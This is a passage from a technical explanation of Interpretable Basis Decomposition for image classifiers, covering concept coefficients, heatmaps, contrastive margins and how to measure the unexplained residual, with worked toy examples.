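The coefficient of "hedge" drops from 3 to 1.5 when "flower" is added as a second concept, although the class vector and the "hedge" vector stay the same. It drops because the two concept vectors overlap. The "flower" vector has 0.6 in its first entry, so 2.5 units of "flower" contribute 1.5 of the class vector's 3 in that entry, and "hedge" contributes only the remaining 1.5. The same effect occurs in regression, where a coefficient measures what one variable adds once the others are in the model.

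The coefficient 1.5 is therefore how much "hedge" the sum needs when it also includes "flower", not how much the garden class depends on hedges. The dot product $w \cdot q$ for "hedge" is 3 whichever other concepts are in the sum. But dot products can't serve as coefficients, because they count the overlap between concepts twice. Adding 3 units of "hedge" to 3.4 of "flower" gives $(5.04, 2.72, 0)$, which overshoots $w$ in the first two entries.

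In a real vocabulary, many concepts overlap. Suppose that the garden's vocabulary also has "shrub", with the vector $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, which lies between "hedge" and "flower". All three vectors now lie in one plane, and there are many ways to reach the same point in it:

| How the coefficients are found | Hedge | Flower | Shrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with hedge and flower | 1.50 | 2.50 | – |
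| Greedy algorithm with all three available | 0.33 | – | 3.33 |
| Pseudoinverse with all three | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

Every row leaves the same residual, $(0, 0, 1)$, and so does any average of the rows. One of these explanations has flowers as the main ingredient of a garden and another has no flowers, but the network gives no basis for preferring either. The greedy algorithm ends with "shrub" and "hedge" because "shrub" has the largest dot product with $w$ (3.6), and once "hedge" is included, adding "flower" doesn't reduce the residual. The pseudoinverse ends with all three because, when several solutions fit equally well, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which tends to spread the weight across the concepts.

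IBD's coefficients are unique for a given set of chosen concepts, though the choice of set isn't. Least squares leaves a residual at right angles to every concept with a positive coefficient, and so to any weighted sum of those concepts. Adding a candidate that is such a sum can't shorten the residual, so the greedy algorithm doesn't add it. This is why *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* can safely assume that the concepts selected for a class are linearly independent.

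The greedy algorithm also doesn't always find the best set. If we leave out "shrub" again and add "path", whose vector is $(0, 2, 1)$ scaled to length one, then 3 units of "hedge" and 2.24 of "path" give the garden's weights exactly. The greedy algorithm misses this pair because it begins with "flower", which has the largest dot product with $w$. The best partner for "flower" is "hedge", so after two rounds a residual of length 1 remains. If the algorithm is allowed a third concept, it adds "path", and the refit then reduces the coefficient of "flower" to zero.

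Concepts that nearly coincide cause a further problem. For two concepts whose vectors have the dot product $\rho$, least squares gives

$$s_1 = \frac{w \cdot q_1 - \rho\,(w \cdot q_2)}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The denominator is 0.64 for "hedge" and "flower", where $\rho$ is 0.6, but only 0.08 for "flower" and "shrub", where $\rho$ is 0.96. A change of 0.1 in $w \cdot q$ for either "flower" or "shrub" would move both of their coefficients by more than 1, in opposite directions. A change of 0.1 can easily occur because concept vectors vary so much with the images used to train them.

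One remedy is to remove overlapping concepts from the vocabulary beforehand. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and SpLiCE writes its vector for an image, not for a class, as a weighted sum of vectors for words and two-word phrases. They removed concepts until no two had a cosine above 0.9, and also dropped any phrase that was nearly the average of its two words. In the garden example, the same rule would remove either "flower" or "shrub". That would make the coefficients steadier, but a person would still have decided, by setting a threshold, which of the two names could appear. Pruning pairs also doesn't remove overlaps among three or more concepts. SpLiCE keeps 15,000 concepts, far more than CLIP's vectors have entries, and has to rely on sparsity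 and positive weights to choose among them.

### Positive and negative coefficients

One reason Zhou and colleagues give for allowing only positive coefficients is that negated concepts are harder to understand. Bhalla and colleagues cite them and add that a few concepts have an opposite, as "day" has "night", but it is hard to say what the opposite of "tiger" would be. They also found that CLIP's vectors for opposite words do not point in opposite directions, so negating the vector for "day" does not give the vector for "night". They put both words in such a pair in the vocabulary and let each have its own positive weight.

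Positive coefficients also prevent some misleading fits. For the garden class, $w \cdot q$ for "flower" is 3.4, and "flower" on its own gets a large positive coefficient. But if the sum could use only "flower" and "shrub", with either sign allowed, the best fit would be 4.29 units of "shrub" minus 0.71 of "flower". The minus sign only corrects for the excess that "shrub" adds, but a reader would conclude that flowers count against a garden. With positive coefficients, the fit is 3.6 units of "shrub" and no "flower", which is slightly worse (residual length 1.02 instead of 1) but much less confusing.

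But classifiers use negative evidence. Sky in a photograph is good evidence that it doesn't show a bedroom, so training rewards the network for lowering the "bedroom" score when it detects sky. Suppose there are two features, one for beds and one for sky, and "bedroom" has $w = (2, -1.5)$. If coefficients can have either sign, the decomposition is 2 units of "bed" minus 1.5 of "sky". If they must be positive, only "bed" remains, and the whole effect of sky goes into the residual, unlabeled even though "sky" is in the vocabulary.

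The effect of sky can also appear under another concept's name. The upper part of a photograph usually shows either a ceiling or the sky, so a detector for "ceiling" probably learns to subtract evidence of sky. If we add "ceiling" to the vocabulary with the vector $(0.6, -0.8)$, the greedy algorithm picks it first and ends with 1.88 units of "ceiling" and 0.88 of "bed". This leaves no residual and both coefficients are positive, but "ceiling" is now the main ingredient of a bedroom in a network that has no feature for ceilings. The network does have a feature for sky, and "ceiling" was the only way to express the absence of sky.

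So requiring positive coefficients doesn't remove subtraction from the explanation, because the concept vectors can still have negative entries. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the same arrangement in a method that learns concept vectors from a model's representations. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the usual choice for this task, requires both the vectors and their weights to be non-negative. The representations contain negative numbers, so the method keeps this requirement only for the weights.

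The argument for positive coefficients is stronger for images than for classes, because an image can't contain a negative amount of something. SpLiCE describes images, so restricting it to positive coefficients suits it. A class weight vector is a rule for telling one class from others, and such rules normally include evidence against the class. A negative coefficient on "sky" for a bedroom makes sense, although some others, such as one on "tail" for a topiary garden, would be hard to interpret. ELUDE, a later method that predicts a network's output from concept labels, allows negative weights.

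The absence of sky can add to an indoor picture's score, depending on where the scale for "sky" has its zero. If $q \cdot a$ is zero when no sky is present, a coefficient of −1.5 contributes nothing to that picture's score, and only pictures with sky lose points. But IBD discards the detector's offset, so $q \cdot a$ may well be negative for a picture without sky. Multiplying that value by a negative coefficient would give a positive contribution, and the explanation could then show the absence of sky as raising the score.

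### Lasso and orthogonal matching pursuit

The hard part of IBD's problem is the limit on the number of concepts. The count of non-zero coefficients changes in jumps, so no gradient shows which way to go. *Lasso* replaces the count with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{s} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\lVert w - \sum_j s_j q_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |s_j|.$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more coefficients are exactly zero. *Decompose the model* (2024) uses this objective to write the feature vector at each position of an image as a sum of a few concept vectors plus a residual. The objective works just as well for a class weight vector, and IBD's restriction to positive coefficients is easy to add.

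In the garden with "hedge" and "flower", every coefficient is zero while $\lambda$ is above 3.4. As $\lambda$ falls, "flower" enters first and "hedge" follows at 2.4. This is the same order as in the greedy algorithm, but lasso gives the concepts smaller coefficients. An explanation with "flower" alone requires a $\lambda$ of at least 2.4, which limits its coefficient to 1.0, whereas least squares gives 3.4. With $\lambda = 1$, "hedge" gets 0.88 and "flower" 1.88, and the residual has a length of 1.5 instead of 1. A residual from lasso therefore includes some weight that the chosen concepts could have explained. The usual correction is to choose the concepts with lasso and then refit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

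Lasso considers all the concepts together, so its result doesn't depend on a first pick that may be wrong, but it doesn't solve the problem of overlapping concepts. With "shrub" in the vocabulary and a very small penalty, lasso also selects "shrub" and "hedge", because their coefficients add up to 3.67 while those of "hedge" and "flower" add up to 4. This tie-break favours the smaller total and, like the pseudoinverse's, isn't based on anything about gardens.

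A preference for few terms has its own drawback. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes a classifier that predicts the class from concept scores. To limit the number of concepts without counting them, the method uses the elastic net, which penalises both absolute values and squares. The classifier also has sparse weights, which made it rely too heavily on a single concept. The method therefore switches off random concepts during training, forcing the classifier to spread its weight over more of them. This result doesn't carry over directly to IBD, which explains existing weights rather than learning its own, but it suggests that a short list can exaggerate how much depends on the top concept.

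*Orthogonal matching pursuit*, a standard algorithm in signal processing, is closer to what IBD does. It also adds one concept per round and then refits all the coefficients. To pick the concept, IBD tries a full refit for each candidate, while matching pursuit computes each candidate's dot product with the current residual, takes the largest in absolute value and refits once. Matching pursuit takes less computation, though either method is fast with a few hundred concepts and classes.

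Matching pursuit and IBD can choose different concepts. After "flower", the garden's residual is $(0.96, -0.72, 1)$. Suppose the vocabulary also has "pond", with vector $(0, 0, 1)$. Its dot product with the residual is 1, while that of "hedge" is 0.96, so matching pursuit takes "pond" and leaves a residual of length 1.2. IBD takes "hedge" and leaves a residual of length 1. The refit explains the difference, since adding "hedge" lets the coefficient of "flower" shrink to a better value, while adding "pond" doesn't change it. With three concepts, both methods arrive at 1.5 units of "hedge", 2.5 of "flower" and 1 of "pond". Standard matching pursuit also allows negative coefficients, so IBD's restriction would have to be added to it.

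IBD, as Yeh and colleagues describe it, fixes the number of concepts and looks for the best fit. In SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues instead set a minimum cosine similarity between the image's vector and the weighted sum, and look for the fewest concepts that achieve it, before relaxing the count in the standard way. They recommend about 10 to 30 concepts per image, partly because Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a limit of 32. For classes, one advantage of fixing the fit instead of capping the list at seven concepts is that the list's length would show how hard the class is to put into words.

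### Scene classes and their ingredients

A decomposition of $w$ describes the class as a whole, independent of any particular image. Zhou and colleagues drew these decompositions as diagrams, with scene classes from Places365 on the left and concepts from Broden on the right. Each coefficient is drawn as a link, and larger coefficients have thicker links. They regard the links as rules by which a network composes its classes from simpler concepts.

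One diagram shows several classes of a single ResNet18 whose weighted sums all include "cliff", but with different coefficients. Zhou and colleagues conclude that "cliff" matters more to some of these classes than to others. This may be right, but the diagram alone isn't enough to show it, because each class has its own set of concepts. Two classes could both have a dot product of 3 with "cliff" but coefficients of 3 and 1.5 if one of them also had "mountain" in its sum, as happened with "hedge". Doubling the length of $w$ would also double all its coefficients. A fairer comparison would scale the class weight vectors to the same length and fit them all with the same concepts.

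Another diagram compares four networks on the same classes, "dining hall" and "shoe shop". All four treat "shoe" as an important concept for "shoe shop", but they differ on the other concepts. VGG16 adds "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet adds "glass" and "check-in-desk" (both are the retrained versions with pooling). The agreement on "shoe" is the more convincing result. Each network has its own features and concept vectors, so the method doesn't force the four to pick the same concept out of 660.

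The differences are harder to interpret. "Shoe" and "boot" probably have similar vectors, so a small change can decide whether the greedy algorithm picks one, the other or both. "Boot" in VGG16's list may mean that this network uses boots as a separate clue, or only that its vectors for the two concepts overlap a little less. AlexNet's "glass" is doubtful because AlexNet had the least accurate concept classifiers of the four networks, and a poor "glass" detector may be responding to bright display shelves. "Price tag" is the most informative of the four concepts because it is unlikely to be a proxy for a shoe.

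### From one term to one term per feature

The class activation map and the breakdown into single units are also decompositions of $w$, and Zhou and colleagues describe them as the two extreme cases of IBD. CAM leaves the class weight vector whole. In the terms of this section, its sum has a single term, $w$ itself with a coefficient of 1. The unit-by-unit breakdown has one vector for each feature, so its coefficients are simply the entries of $w$, and the names come from Network Dissection. For the garden:

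| Method | Vectors in the sum | Coefficients | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | (3, 2, 1) | 1 | none |
| IBD | hedge, flower | 1.5, 2.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Single units | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 3, 2, 1 | none |

CAM has no residual because it doesn't break the class vector into concepts, and the only name in its sum is "garden". A sum over single units has no residual either, because the units form an orthogonal basis. Their coefficients are unique and don't depend on one another, which avoids the problem with "shrub". But the sum has 2,048 terms for every class in ResNet50, and the coefficients can be negative. The vectors are also the same for bedrooms and airports, whereas IBD selects new concepts for each class, on the principle that a good explanation depends on context. Some units may also have no name. If Network Dissection has no label for the third unit, the 1 that IBD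 leaves in its residual appears in the unit-by-unit sum as the coefficient of that unnamed unit.

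## From a class to a single image: contributions and heatmaps

A class keeps the same coefficients for every image, but its score changes with each one. To explain the score of a single image, IBD takes the dot product of the class's weighted sum with the image's feature vector:

$$w \cdot a + b = s_1 (q_1 \cdot a) + \dots + s_n (q_n \cdot a) + r \cdot a + b.$$

Each term $s_i (q_i \cdot a)$ is the *contribution* of one concept, and $r \cdot a$ is the contribution of the residual. The two sides are equal for every image and any choice of concepts, because the residual makes up the difference.

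Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe the same distinction for ordinary regression. The coefficients explain the model as a whole, and the coefficients times the inputs explain one prediction.

The garden class from the previous section had the weights $(3, 2, 1)$, which IBD split into 1.5 units of "hedge", 2.5 of "flower" and the residual $(0, 0, 1)$. With the bias set to zero, three invented photographs get these scores:

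| Feature vector $a$ | Hedge | Flower | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| (4, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 4) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.8 |

"Flower" has the largest coefficient, but it contributes only 0.5 of the 4.8 score in the last row, because $q \cdot a$ for "flower" is just 0.2 in that photograph. The residual vector is the same in all three rows, yet it supplies 11% of the score in the first row and 83% in the last.

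The photograph with features $(4, 0, 1)$ shows the effect of overlapping concepts. Only the first of the features in the "hedge" and "flower" vectors is active, and "hedge" alone would describe it. "Flower" still contributes 6, the same as "hedge", because its vector has 0.6 in its first entry. A large contribution from "flower" therefore doesn't guarantee that the photograph contains flowers.

IBD requires positive coefficients, but a contribution can still be negative, because $q \cdot a$ is negative when the image's features point away from the concept vector.

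### Two explanations in full

Zhou and colleagues give contributions as percentages. Their explanation of the "topiary garden" photograph is:

| Term | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

The named concepts account for 54.02% of the total. The bias has no share of its own, so the percentages seem to be shares of $w \cdot a$ rather than of the full score.

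For a photograph of a living room, "wall" contributes 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3%, "table" 6.25% and the residual 40.2%. These add up to 80.55%, and the other 19.45% belongs to concepts the diagram omits. If "table" is the third-largest concept, none of the missing ones exceeds 6.25%, so there are at least four. Four would bring the total to seven concepts, the same number as for the topiary garden.

A person might look for hedges, sculptures and flowers in a topiary garden, but not for tails or sheep. Yet "tail" and "sheep" together contribute more (11.13%) than "sculpture" and "flower" (8.61%). Zhou and colleagues don't comment on "tail" or "sheep". Gardeners often clip bushes into animal shapes, so the network may have learned features of animal bodies that help it recognise topiary. If so, "tail" is a useful part of the explanation.

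The network may also have detected something that neither word describes. A clipped bush and a sheep are both rounded and rough, often with grass underneath, so the vector for "sheep" may overlap with features of bushes, as "flower" overlapped with "hedge" in the example. IBD also drops the offset of each concept's classifier, so "sheep" can contribute 4.53% to a photograph in which the classifier would not detect a sheep. "Brush" is ambiguous too, since it could mean undergrowth or a tool. We can't resolve these questions from the percentages, but it helps to know where in the picture each contribution comes from.

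### A heatmap for each concept

When the feature vector is an average over grid positions, the contribution of a concept is an average too:

$$s_i (q_i \cdot a) = s_i \, q_i \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} A_{xy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} s_i (q_i \cdot A_{xy}).$$

The same step produces the class activation map (CAM), but with $w$ in place of $s_i q_i$. The values $q_i \cdot A_{xy}$ form the heatmap for concept $i$. Zhou and colleagues note that the concept heatmaps can be summed to reconstruct the CAM heatmap. The sum is exact only if we multiply each map by its coefficient and include a map for the residual.

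Suppose that the garden photograph with $a = (2, 1, 1)$ has two grid positions, with features $(4, 0, 0)$ on the left and $(0, 2, 2)$ on the right:

| Map | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedge | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| flower | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| residual | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| CAM | 12 | 6 | 9 |

The CAM is the sum of the three maps at each position. Splitting it reveals that the right half gets nothing from "hedge", but the separate maps can also mislead. The map for "flower" is brighter on the left, where the only active feature is the one that defines a hedge. So if the map for "sheep" were brightest on a clipped bush, it would show where the component named "sheep" raised the score, but not whether the bush was shaped like a sheep or only had a similar texture.

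Rescaling heatmaps can also confuse readers. The more recent method in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also gives each named concept, such as "pointy ears", its own heatmap, and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. This makes each map easy to read, but a minor concept's brightest spot then looks as strong as the main concept's. Readers need the contributions next to the maps to tell the difference.

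That method's maps show where a concept's vector helps to reconstruct the image's features, not where the concept raises a class's score. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) draws separate maps for these, a *concept activation map* for the concept's presence and a *concept relevance map* for its effect on the class. In IBD, the two maps have the same pattern, because each concept is a single direction and its effect is the coefficient times its presence. In MCD, a concept can span several directions, so it may be equally present in two places but raise the class score in one and lower it in the other.

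MCD also splits the feature vector rather than the class weight vector. It treats the part of the feature vector orthogonal to the concepts as one more component, so its contributions, like IBD's, add up to the class score.

### Networks without average pooling

AlexNet and VGG16 have no fixed vector $w$ to decompose unless someone replaces their fully connected layers with pooling and retrains them. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this raised VGG16's error on ImageNet from 30.38% to 33.40%, and proposes a way to draw heatmaps without retraining.

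Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score at each grid position, which measures how fast the score would change if each feature changed there. It averages the gradient over all positions to get one vector,

$$w(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial A_{xy}},$$

and uses it as CAM uses $w$. Selvaraju and colleagues call these averaged gradients a "partial linearization" of the layers above the grid. They also set negative values in the map to zero, because they want to show only what supports the class. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position and proportional to $w$, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM heatmap apart from scale and the removal of negative values.

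To extend IBD to these networks, Zhou and colleagues decompose $w(a)$ with the same greedy algorithm. Since $w(a)$ depends on the image, each image gets its own concepts, coefficients and residual, and the class no longer has a single list of concepts. The explanations of two crosswalk photographs may have no concept in common, and the difference may come from the gradient, the features or both.

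The contributions no longer have to add up to the score either. They add up to $w(a) \cdot a$, which can differ a lot from what the network computed because the gradient is averaged. Suppose a network has one feature, two positions and a single fully connected layer, with a weight of 3 for the left position and −1 for the right. If the feature is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, the score is $3 - 2 = 1$. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1, so its map is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, making the right side brighter even though it lowered the score.

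Draelos and Carin found this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature by its gradient at each position before summing over features. In the example it gives 3 and −2. They prove that its map matches how the score is computed in any CNN that ends in one fully connected layer. The proof doesn't cover VGG16, which has three fully connected layers. An IBD version of HiResCAM would have to decompose a separate vector for every position, so a reader would get dozens of explanations for one image.

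### Heatmaps in vision transformers

The split into contributions works for a ViT with a linear head as it does for a ResNet, because it only requires a score of the form $w \cdot a + b$. The heatmaps are more difficult because in most ViTs $a$ comes from the class token, which is not an average of patch vectors.

The class token can still be written as a sum of a different kind. Every layer of the transformer adds something to it, and the part that an attention layer adds is itself a sum over the patches and the class token. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) uses this to take apart CLIP's image vectors. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) states the result as

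$$z = z_0 + \sum_l m_l + \sum_{l,h,t} c_{l,h,t},$$

where $z$ is the final state of the class token and $z_0$ its starting value. The term $m_l$ comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer $l$, a small network that processes each token separately, and $c_{l,h,t}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ brings in from token $t$.

Taking the dot product of each $c_{l,h,t}$ with a concept vector and adding up the results for each patch gives a heatmap. The heatmap leaves out $z_0$ and the MLP terms, which don't belong to any patch. By the later layers, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a bright patch doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is at that spot in the image. Transformers that restrict attention to windows or blocks of patches need a different formula.

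Some ViTs do average the patch vectors, and then the order of averaging and dot product matters again. These networks often apply *layer normalisation* to the average before the last layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry. The score, without the bias, is

$$w \cdot a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_p w \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot (A_p - \bar{A}_p)}{\sigma} + w \cdot \beta,$$

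where $A_p$ is the vector of patch $p$, $\bar{A}_p$ is the mean of its entries and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This looks like a sum over patches, but $\sigma$ depends on all the patches together. The terms are separate only if $\sigma$ is held at the value it had for this image. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation* handles the normalisation of the class token in the same way, by recording the mean and standard deviation as the network processes the image.

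With $\sigma$ fixed, the map correctly divides up the score that the network gave. It doesn't predict the score after a patch is removed, because removing a patch changes $\sigma$ and so rescales the contributions of all the others. (If the network normalises each patch before averaging, the sum over the normalised patches is exact without this step.)

### An airplane in a crosswalk

Zhou and colleagues use explanations of single images to look for faults in networks. They show three photographs that VGG16 and ResNet18 both classify correctly. For VGG16, the concept "airplane" contributes to the "crosswalk" score and "sofa" to the "market" score. ResNet18's concepts are more relevant, and Zhou and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that VGG16 may sometimes be "right for the wrong reasons".

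The examples don't confirm this suspicion, though it is a useful one to have about a network. Crosswalks and runways both have white paint on asphalt. If VGG16's "airplane" vector partly detects painted asphalt, the network used relevant evidence and the explanation mislabeled it. VGG16's concept classifiers were less accurate than ResNet18's, which makes misleading labels more likely. The comparison also mixes methods, since the VGG16 explanations use Grad-CAM and the ResNet18 ones use CAM.

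In another example, the networks disagree about a photograph of a recreation room with playing cards spread over a table. ResNet18 classifies it as an "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", while VGG16 classifies it as a "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". The concepts make both mistakes easy to understand, because cards look a little like drawings or maps.

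One way to check such an account is to change the image. *CE-FAM* (2025) did this with a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that a ResNet50 had classified as a goldfinch. Its method, which also assigns contributions to concepts, gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the "indigo bunting" score. After the yellow patches were masked, "indigo bunting" scored higher than "goldfinch", and the network classified the image correctly. This is only one image, but the result is stronger evidence than a plausible list of concepts because the test could have failed.

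IBD would probably have missed this explanation. Its vocabulary has no colours, and allowing only positive coefficients would make it hard to show that yellow counts against an indigo bunting. Even with "yellow" in the vocabulary, a reader would also need the explanation for "goldfinch", because the error depended on both scores.

### Why this class and not another

Because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, adding the same vector $v$ to every class weight vector has no effect on the decision. Each score rises by $v \cdot a$, which cancels:

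$$\frac{e^{z_k + v \cdot a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + v \cdot a}} = \frac{e^{v \cdot a}\, e^{z_k}}{e^{v \cdot a} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The altered network gives the same probabilities for every image, but IBD gives a different explanation. If $v$ is five units of "hedge", the coefficient of "hedge" in the garden class rises from 1.5 to 6.5. For the photograph with $a = (2, 1, 1)$, the contribution of "hedge" rises from 3 out of 9 (33%) to 13 out of 19 (68%).

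In practice, training limits this freedom. The usual loss function changes the class weight vectors in ways that cancel out across classes, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks whatever the vectors have in common. Their average therefore tends towards zero, and a class's score is roughly its difference from the average class's score. In the living room explanation, "wall" may well contribute 24.8% because many of the 365 scene classes are outdoors. It would contribute to "bedroom" for the same reason, so it does little to explain why the network chose "living room" over "bedroom".

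For that, the explanation has to cover the margin. Suppose that the garden's closest rival is "park", with $w' = (2, 0, 3)$ and no bias. The same two concepts give 2 units of "hedge", none of "flower" and a residual of $(0, 0, 3)$. For the photograph with $a = (2, 1, 1)$:

| Term | Garden | Park | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedge | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| flower | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| residual | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 2 |

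"Hedge" contributes a third of the garden score, but it adds even more to the park score, so it counts against the decision. "Garden" wins because of "flower". The residual is only 11% of the garden score, yet it reduces the margin by 2, which is as large as the final margin. Percentages of the margin would be of little help here, since "flower" accounts for 250% of it.

Decomposing the difference between the two weight vectors gives the same result:

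$$w - w' = (1, 2, -2) = -0.5\, q_{\text{hedge}} + 2.5\, q_{\text{flower}} + (0, 0, -2).$$

The two routes agree because both use ordinary least squares with the same concepts. IBD chooses concepts separately for each class, so subtracting two of its explanations may compare "hedge" in one list with "shrub" in the other. The totals would still be right, but the term-by-term comparison would mean little. Its restriction to positive coefficients also suits margins poorly. Applied to $w - w'$, it drops "hedge", reduces the contribution of "flower" to 4.4 and leaves −2.4 in the residual. Negative amounts of a concept, usually considered hard to interpret, are easier to interpret here because −0.5 units of "hedge" for garden over park is the same as 0.5 units for park over garden.

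*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction for heatmaps. It places Grad-CAM among the methods that address only "Why P?", where P is the predicted class, and develops heatmaps that contrast P with another class.

A classifier with 365 classes has 364 margins for each prediction, so someone has to choose the rival. The runner-up is a natural choice. Another is to explain the softmax probability instead of the score, which *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes as a weighted contrast between classes. At the last layer, the gradient of the log-probability of class $k$ is

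$$w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j = \sum_{j \ne k} p_j (w_k - w_j),$$

a sum of margin directions in which likelier rivals count for more. IBD could decompose this vector as it decomposes $w$, though the probabilities $p_j$, and with them the coefficients, would change from image to image.

When the classifier makes a mistake, the most useful class to compare with its prediction is the correct one. To find out why ResNet18 classified the card table image as "art school", one would decompose the margin between "art school" and "recreation room". "Drawing" might still be among the top contributions, but "hand" could easily drop out, since people use their hands in both places.

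## The residual: how much the concepts leave unexplained

Whether a residual looks large depends on what it is compared with, and papers don't always state the comparison. In the garden example, the residual supplied only 11% of one photograph's score, but it reduced the margin over "park" by an amount equal to the final margin.

### Four measures

Two of the measures describe the class and do not depend on any image. The *relative length* of the residual is its length divided by the length of the class weight vector, $\lVert r \rVert / \lVert w \rVert$. For the garden, with $w = (3, 2, 1)$ and $r = (0, 0, 1)$, it is $1/\sqrt{14}$, or 26.7%. The *squared length* share is the square of the relative length, 7.1%.

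Squared lengths are easier to work with than lengths because they add up. Least squares leaves the residual at right angles to the weighted sum of concepts, so by the Pythagorean theorem their squared lengths add up to that of $w$. The garden's weighted sum is $(3, 2, 0)$, with squared length 13, and its residual has squared length 1, which gives $13 + 1 = 14$ for $w$. The concepts therefore have 92.9% of the squared length and the residual has 7.1%. Plain lengths don't add up in this way. The weighted sum is 96.4% as long as $w$ and the residual is 26.7% as long, so subtracting the residual's relative length from 100% doesn't give the part that the concepts explain.

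A residual perpendicular to the weighted sum of concept vectors doesn't show that the explanation is good. MOSAIC's *Projection & residual*, a textbook chapter, points out that a vector can be split into two perpendicular parts in infinitely many ways, one for each direction of the first part. Even a least-squares fit to meaningless vectors would leave a perpendicular residual.

The other two measures depend on the image. They are the residual's share of the score, $r \cdot a / w \cdot a$, and its share of the margin over a rival. Here are all four for two photographs that both have a garden score of 9:

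| Measure | $a = (2, 1, 1)$ | $a = (1, 1, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Squared length | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Share of the garden score | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of the margin between garden and park | −100% | 160% |

In the first photograph, "garden" beats "park" by 2, although the residual favours "park" by 2. In the second, "park" scores 14 and beats "garden" by 5, because the residual favours "park" by 8 and the named concepts favour "garden" by only 3. A reader who saw only the 7.1% would not expect the residual to decide the second result.

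The relative length and the score share are linked by

$$\frac{r \cdot a}{w \cdot a} = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} \cdot \frac{\cos(r, a)}{\cos(w, a)}.$$

The score share is large when the image's features align more closely with the residual than with the class vector. If the features point exactly along $w$, the score share equals the squared length share. So the 7.1% is the residual's share of the score for an ideal garden picture, whose features are in the same proportions as the class weights, and real pictures can be far from this ideal.

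Score shares can also be negative, which makes their average hard to interpret. If the residual's share is 50% in one image and −50% in another, the mean is zero, even though the residual matters in both. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this cancellation.

The two length measures have a different weakness. Like the coefficients, they can change greatly when we add the same vector to every class's weights, although this changes no decision. If we add $(0, 0, 5)$, the garden's weights become $(3, 2, 6)$ and its residual becomes $(0, 0, 6)$. The relative length rises from 26.7% to 85.7%, though training makes such an extreme case unlikely in a real network. The residual's part of a margin stays the same if both classes have least-squares fits with the same concepts. An amount is a better way to report that part than a percentage, because the margin may be small.

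### The figure of 65.9%

Zhou and colleagues report that IBD's explanations have a mean residual of 65.9% for scene classification with ResNet50 and the vocabulary of 660 concepts. They take this to suggest that most of the network's behaviour is orthogonal to the explained concepts.

Zhou and colleagues don't say what their mean residual of 65.9% is a percentage of. They introduce it as a way to examine the residual's "magnitude", which suggests a length. But they attribute it to "explanations", and the percentages in their explanations of single images are shares of the score. The two residuals they show in full, 45.97% for the topiary garden and 40.2% for the living room, are both well below the mean. They may have used another measure for the mean, or just chosen examples that worked well. The README of CSAILVision's code doesn't define the percentage either, and its pretrained example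 is a ResNet18, so running the demo as supplied would not reproduce the figure. It's also unclear whether they averaged over classes or over images.

The choice makes a considerable difference:

| If 65.9% is the residual's ... | then the named concepts account for ... |
|---|---|
| relative length | 56.6% of the squared length of $w$ |
| squared length | 34.1% of the squared length of $w$ |
| share of the score | 34.1% of the score, on average |

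If the figure is a relative length, the weighted sum is longer than the residual (75.2% of the length of $w$ against 65.9%), so "most" is too strong. With either of the other measures, "most" is fair.

As in any least-squares fit, the residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the concepts that IBD selected for the class. Part of it may therefore point towards some of the hundreds of concepts in the vocabulary that IBD left out.

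The 65.9% is the size of the residual, the part that IBD does *not* explain, but *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) says in a footnote that IBD can explain 65.9% of "the network's neurons", citing Zhou and colleagues. IBD also decomposes class weight vectors, not neurons. The footnote compares this number with 52.9% for Network Dissection and with ELUDE's own upper limit of 78.0%, which is the share of images on which a substitute classifier gives the same class as the network. A classifier can agree with the network on most images and still have quite different weights, so these percentages wouldn't be comparable even if the IBD figure were correct.

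### Large residuals with no missing concept

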